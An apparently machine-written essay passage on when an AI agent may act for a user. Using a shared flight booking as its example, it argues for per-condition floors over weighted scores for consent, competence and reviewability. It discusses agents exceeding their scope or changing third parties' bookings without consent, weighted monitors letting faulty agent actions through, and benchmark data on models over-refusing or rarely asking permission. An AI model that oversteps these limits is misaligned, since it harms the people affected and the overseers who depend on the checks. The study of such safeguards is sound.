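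Ben can ratify the change to his ticket if the agent claimed to be acting for him. If it didn't, he can still accept the new date and drop his complaint. That settles the matter between them, but it is more like forgiving a wrong than consenting to the change. The agent shouldn't treat it as permission to change his ticket next time.

### Acts for which review is enough

Later review can replace asking first when someone can restore the previous state fully and quickly, nobody has learned anything private, and the person affected hears about the act in time and can reverse it as easily as she could have refused it. The harm in the meantime should also be small. Acts on the principal's own affairs are the easiest cases. For example, Alice's agent can rename her files if the old names are recoverable, or pick her a window seat if she can change it back for free.

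Acts that affect other people qualify less often, because the agent knows less about what problems a temporary change would cause them. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar is probably fine in an office where colleagues regularly move one another's meetings, but it isn't if one of them has to arrange childcare.

Review should come in addition to authority and consent when an agent makes payments that nobody can refund, handles private information, sends messages in someone's name, or changes what a third party owns or has booked. When an emergency justifies acting without asking, the agent should report what it did as soon as it can, so that the person can stop anything still under way.

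## Whether every condition must hold

Suppose Alice's agent has changed hundreds of flights without a mistake, the airline and the bank keep good records, and Alice has approved the fee, but Ben hasn't answered. Only his consent is missing, and the agent needs a rule for whether it may go ahead.

One option is to give each condition a floor, a minimum that the act must meet however well it does on the other conditions. Decision researchers call this approach non-compensatory. Another option is to score each condition and act if the total is high enough. This approach is compensatory, because strength in one condition can offset weakness in another.

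The best reason to set a floor for each condition is that the conditions protect different people. The agent's skill benefits Alice but doesn't compensate Ben for a seat he never agreed to give up. This reason is weaker when one person bears all the risk. Alice can sensibly let an unreliable agent sort her own files if she can see and undo everything it does, so good review can make up for some incompetence in such cases.

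### The Right-to-Act argument

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, makes a formal case for floors, under the name "Right-to-Act". The proposal starts from a list of required conditions, C₁ to Cₙ. An act *a* either meets a condition, which gives it the value 1, or fails it, which gives it 0. The system allows the act only if

C₁(a) = C₂(a) = … = Cₙ(a) = 1

Otherwise it waits, passes the decision to a person or asks for more information. Lavi treats these as proper outcomes and not as errors.

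A scoring system instead gives each feature of the act a value x between 0 and 1 and a weight w, and allows the act if the total reaches a threshold θ:

w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + … + wₘxₘ(a) ≥ θ

Lavi uses a counterexample to prove that the two systems differ. In it, an act fails one required condition, but its other values are high enough to reach the threshold by themselves. The scoring system allows this act, while the floors block it. Lavi concludes that no choice of weights can guarantee legitimacy unless the designer turns the score into a set of hard constraints.

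In the paper's case study, a platform's AI proposes to disable a user's account immediately. The account has drawn repeated automated flags, resembles known malicious accounts and has a suspicious history, and the model is highly confident. Together, these factors pass the threshold. But nobody has checked the context, and the signals might come from a hacked device or from people coordinating their reports. If checking the context is a required condition, the system must escalate the case or request more information.

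Lavi invented this case, and its outcome follows from the assumption that the check is required. Waiting also carries a risk, since a real attacker could keep using the account.

The theorem also assumes that some condition must hold individually, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks consent is just one consideration among several. The proof works only if the other values can reach the threshold without the failed condition, and a designer can set the threshold too high for that. Lavi would say that such a score has become a set of hard constraints. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the result close to true by definition.

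Lavi leaves others to choose the conditions and how to test them, and doesn't claim that every decision reduces to yes-or-no answers. So Alice's agent can't use the theorem to work out whether it needs Ben's consent, or what would count as having it.

### Working the numbers

Suppose a designer scores consent, capability and reviewability from 0 to 1, weights them equally, and lets the agent act on an average of 0.6 or more. (The scores are illustrative, since there is no agreed scale for any of the three.) Ben hasn't answered, so consent scores 0, while capability and reviewability score 1 each. The average is 0.67, so the agent moves him.

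A higher threshold would prevent this, but it would also block acts that seem fine. An act can score just under 0.5 on one condition and 1 on the other two. To exclude every such act, the threshold must be at least (0.5 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.83. That threshold would also reject an act that scores 0.8 on all three.

| Consent | Capability | Reviewability | Average | Threshold of 0.6 | Threshold of 0.833 | Floors of 0.5 |
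|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | Act | Don't act | Don't act |
| 0.49 | 1 | 1 | 0.830 | Act | Don't act | Don't act |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.800 | Act | Don't act | Act |

Adding conditions makes this worse, since five equally weighted conditions would require a threshold of 0.9. Changing the weights doesn't help much. With three conditions, if consent has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, a threshold of 0.6 excludes every act with consent below 0.5. But an act with full consent, no competence and no records scores 0.8 and passes.

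The rules can give the same decisions when each condition is either met or not met. With three equally weighted conditions, for example, any threshold above 0.67 requires all three. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) proves a general version for scores that add up warning signals, where an act is refused once the total reaches a threshold. If the signals are yes or no and each can occur alone, the score gives the same decision as a set of floors in every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, so that any single warning is enough for a refusal.

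Designers don't always set their scores up this way. Zabolotnii cites a vendor's introductory example in which software quarantines a message once a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. An 85% probability that the message is asking for login details adds only 0.38 to the sum, so the message gets through if nothing else looks wrong.

Zabolotnii also compared the rules on 174 constructed cases, half of them faulty, in which a coding agent tries to write to a file. With the vendor's weights and threshold, the score let through 80 of the 87 faulty cases. After Zabolotnii tuned it in hindsight, it made the same decisions as the floors and caught all 87. But the detectors had already been improved using these cases. When another company's model wrote 79 new faulty cases without seeing the detectors, the floors and the tuned score both let through the same 35. Some of those were outside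 what the detectors were meant to catch, but even without them the floors missed 16 of 62.

So a floor works only if the system can detect when an act falls below it. An agent that treats the booking as Alice's alone won't detect that Ben's consent is missing, and no rule for combining the conditions can correct that.

### Whether consent comes in degrees

A consent score of 0.8 could mean that the agent is 80% sure Ben said yes, in which case it can often get better evidence by asking him again. The score could also mean that Ben's consent is only partly valid, which is a more controversial idea.

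Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) argue in *Consenting Under Coercion* that the validity of consent comes in degrees, contrary to the usual view that consent is either valid or invalid. When someone agrees to an act under severe pressure from a third party, their consent may weaken but not remove the recipient's duty not to do it. A strong enough reason can then make the act permissible, although it still wrongs the person who agreed.

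If they are right, consent doesn't always have to meet a fixed minimum. But only a reason for doing the act, such as preventing serious harm, can make up for weak consent. Neither a good log nor the agent's skill at moving people is a reason to move Ben, so even on this view, capability and reviewability can't make up for missing consent.

An agent can also combine floors with weighing. *PAVE* (2026), a design for simulated agents that decide whether to break a rule, includes a legitimacy threshold. Below the threshold, the agent must follow the rule whatever the benefit of breaking it, while above it the agent weighs risk, benefit and other factors. Alice's agent could likewise rule out every flight that fails a condition, then weigh price against departure time among the rest.

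### Mateescu's five conditions

The same question applies to Mateescu's list of conditions. He writes that delegation remains legitimate "only if" users keep meaningful ways to supervise, revise and judge it, and that oversight can't make it legitimate if users couldn't authorise it or limit its scope. These sound like minimums that must each be met, though he doesn't discuss scoring. For each condition, he gives a question and some indicators an assessor could look for.

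| Condition | Question | Indicators | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Can users decide what they delegate, and change it? | Detailed permissions, explicit settings, ways to revoke | Authority comes from default settings or broad consent |
| Bounded scope | Does the authority have clear limits? | Spending limits, task boundaries, rules for escalation | The agent's activity grows beyond what the user understood |
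| Intelligible oversight | Can users reconstruct what the agent did and why? | Logs, explanations, summaries | The chain of delegation is too opaque to follow |
| Contestability | Can users interrupt, challenge or reverse an act? | Overrides, rollback, appeals, human review | Users can't challenge an act once the agent has done it |
| Preservation of practical human capacities | Can users keep supervising, understanding and judging? | Periodic reviews, active confirmations | Constant background delegation leaves users less involved |

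The first two conditions correspond to authority, and the next two to reviewability. The last adds a new concern, that people may lose skills they no longer use. If an agent handles all of Alice's travel for years, she may no longer notice when a fare is absurd or a connection is too short.

Mateescu supports this with Gerlich's survey of 666 people, which found that frequent users of AI tools tended to do worse on critical thinking. The survey didn't study agents, and an association can't show that the tools caused the difference. Tomašev and colleagues share the worry and suggest that a system should perhaps occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to an agent, so that they can still judge the results.

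It would be odd to make this a minimum requirement for every act. No single flight change makes Alice incompetent, so the condition applies better to her whole pattern of delegation. She may also be happy to forget how airline websites work, but she most needs to keep the ability to recognise a bad result.

The list leaves out the consent of affected parties, because every question in it is about the user's relation to the system. Alice could authorise, limit, follow and reverse everything her agent does, and keep all her skills, while it rearranged Ben's week without his consent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the delegator's consent doesn't settle whether an act that changes another person's world is legitimate. In the material it examined, effects on third parties were often visible, but those people rarely got notice of the act or a way to challenge it. The list also doesn't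 include the agent's competence as a separate condition.

### Small tasks

A serious objection to setting a floor for every condition is that it would make agents useless for small tasks. People delegate renaming files, declining newsletters and choosing seats because they don't want to think about them. If the agent had to get specific approval, prove its competence and assemble independent records each time, people would do these things faster themselves. Pochampally (2026) says in *DelegationBench* that asking about everything defeats the purpose of having an agent.

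The reply is that the minimum requirements don't have to be equally strict for every act, and that people can meet them in advance. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks. For high-stakes tasks, they would grant access only while the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate. *Delegation Rights* would accept light checks for comparing products, but calls for stronger authorisation and logging for payments, social messages and acts that materially affect third parties.

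Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, takes a similar approach in guidance published in January 2026 and announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA tells organisations to define checkpoints where a person must approve an agent's actions, such as high-stakes or irreversible ones.

Floors should rise with the stakes, with the difficulty of reversing the act, and with how far it intrudes on other people. For Alice's travel, they might look like this:

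| Act | Permission | Competence | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a free seat for Alice that she can change back | Her standing permission | Mistakes are easy for her to spot | The agent's report and the booking page |
| Pay 180 euros to move Alice's ticket | Her approval of the date and fee | The agent can check whether the payment worked | Records from the airline and the bank |
| Move Ben's ticket, with no way back | His own yes to that date and its consequences | The same, with no untested methods unless he accepts the risk | The same, plus a notice to Ben with a way to object |

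This reintroduces some weighing, because someone has to decide how much is at stake. But they decide it for a kind of act, before the agent has a particular result in view. The benefit to Alice doesn't lower the minimum protection for Ben. Commercial pressure shouldn't lower it either, and Tomašev and colleagues want mandatory checks for acts such as financial transactions, even when skipping them would save time.

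Someone also has to classify actions by risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks actions on a dangerous list, then approves those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The lists depend on how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do. If the categories are broad, the gate blocks harmless actions, but very fine categories are hard to maintain.

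Leaving the sorting to the model looks risky. Pochampally gave ten models pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent can either move a thumbnail to the trash or delete it permanently. When an action was irreversible, models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often, depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference.

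When the user hadn't asked for the action, every model's willingness to act fell by at least 78 points. But in 8 of those 12 scenarios, at least two of the three human annotators would still have acted. This supports the objection, since a rigid rule about scope can stop an agent from doing things people wouldn't mind.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of cases when it judged a proposed action, but asked the user in only 4.2% when it had to do the task itself. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. When a written policy determined the answer, the three models Pochampally tested were right at least 97% of the time. The scenarios were short and synthetic, and many of the pairs on stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way, but the results favour writing the floors down over relying on the model to judge when to ask.

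Asking is also less of a burden if the agent can keep working. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that keeps looking for an answer after asking a person, and withdraws the question if it finds one. This can reduce the total burden even if the agent asks more often, so the paper warns against judging agents only by how rarely they ask. An agent can't find Ben's permission by searching, but while it waits for him it can compare fares, and it can withdraw the question if Alice's plans change.

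### Four versions of the flight change

The agent can work through each version in the same order:

1. Work out whose rights the act touches, what is at stake and whether anyone can reverse it. This sets the floors.
2. Check each condition against its floor, and treat "unknown" as a failure, as Zabolotnii's proposal does.
3. If a condition fails, look for a way to meet it or for a smaller act that passes.
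4. If there isn't one, wait or return the decision to the person entitled to make it.

Alice is travelling without Ben and has told her agent to take an earlier flight that day if one is available at no cost. At noon, the agent finds one, and she can change back for free until midnight. Only her ticket is involved, so her standing permission is enough. The agent needs to pick the right flight, and she can check the booking herself. It should make the change and tell her at once, mentioning the midnight deadline. If it had found the flight at 11:55 p.m. while she was asleep, she would have had no real chance to change back, so it should have left the ticket alone.

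Alice and Ben are on the same booking. Changing the date costs 180 euros, and the fare rises at six. At half past five, Ben still hasn't replied. He could lose his seat, and nobody could get it back, so the change requires at least his own agreement to the new date, and silence doesn't count as agreement.

The agent can try to phone Ben and ask the airline for a free hold. It can also ask Alice whether she wants to move without him, since her own ticket passes every check. If the airline can only change the whole booking, both travellers have to approve. *Overlaying Governance* provides for this with grants that are valid only when several principals authorise them. If there is no answer by six o'clock, Ben keeps his seat and Alice may have to pay more. This is a real drawback of having floors, but moving Ben would have made him bear the consequences of Alice's change of plan.

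Both travellers have agreed and the records are good, but the agent can't check its payment because it can't see the booking on the airline's site afterwards. It therefore doesn't meet the minimum standard for competence. Alice can accept that risk for herself but not for Ben.

The agent meets the conditions if it only prepares the change and leaves the payment to Alice. It could also explain the problem to Ben and ask whether he accepts the risk, but this hardly seems worth his time when Alice can make the payment herself.

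**Asking Ben would reveal a secret.** Alice now has a hospital appointment on Wednesday, so she wants to fly on Thursday instead of Tuesday. She has told her agent to keep the appointment private. Ben knows she is on a waiting list, so he will guess the reason if anyone asks him to move.

The agent should first check whether the conflict is real. Ben doesn't need to know Alice's reason to consent, so the agent could often leave it out and, if he asked, refer him to Alice. It must not invent a reason. Leaving the reason out doesn't help here, because the request alone reveals it.

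So the agent may not ask Ben without Alice's permission, and it may not move him without asking him. A scoring rule might let Alice's privacy outweigh Ben's missing consent, and the agent would then keep her secret but take Ben's seat away. With floors, the agent doesn't have to choose between her privacy and his consent, because it can respect both by leaving Ben's ticket alone.

The agent should go back to Alice, explain the problem and let her choose what to do, though she may not like any of the options. She can tell Ben herself or let the agent ask him. She can move only her own ticket, knowing that he will notice and may guess why. Or she can keep the Tuesday flight and ask the hospital for another date.

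The conflict would be harder to avoid if the agent had already moved Ben by mistake. He would need to hear about it in time to object, and any message might reveal what Alice wants kept private. The agent should tell him the new date and how to object, but leave out the reason. He may still guess it, but Alice's privacy doesn't entitle her to hide from Ben what has happened to his seat.
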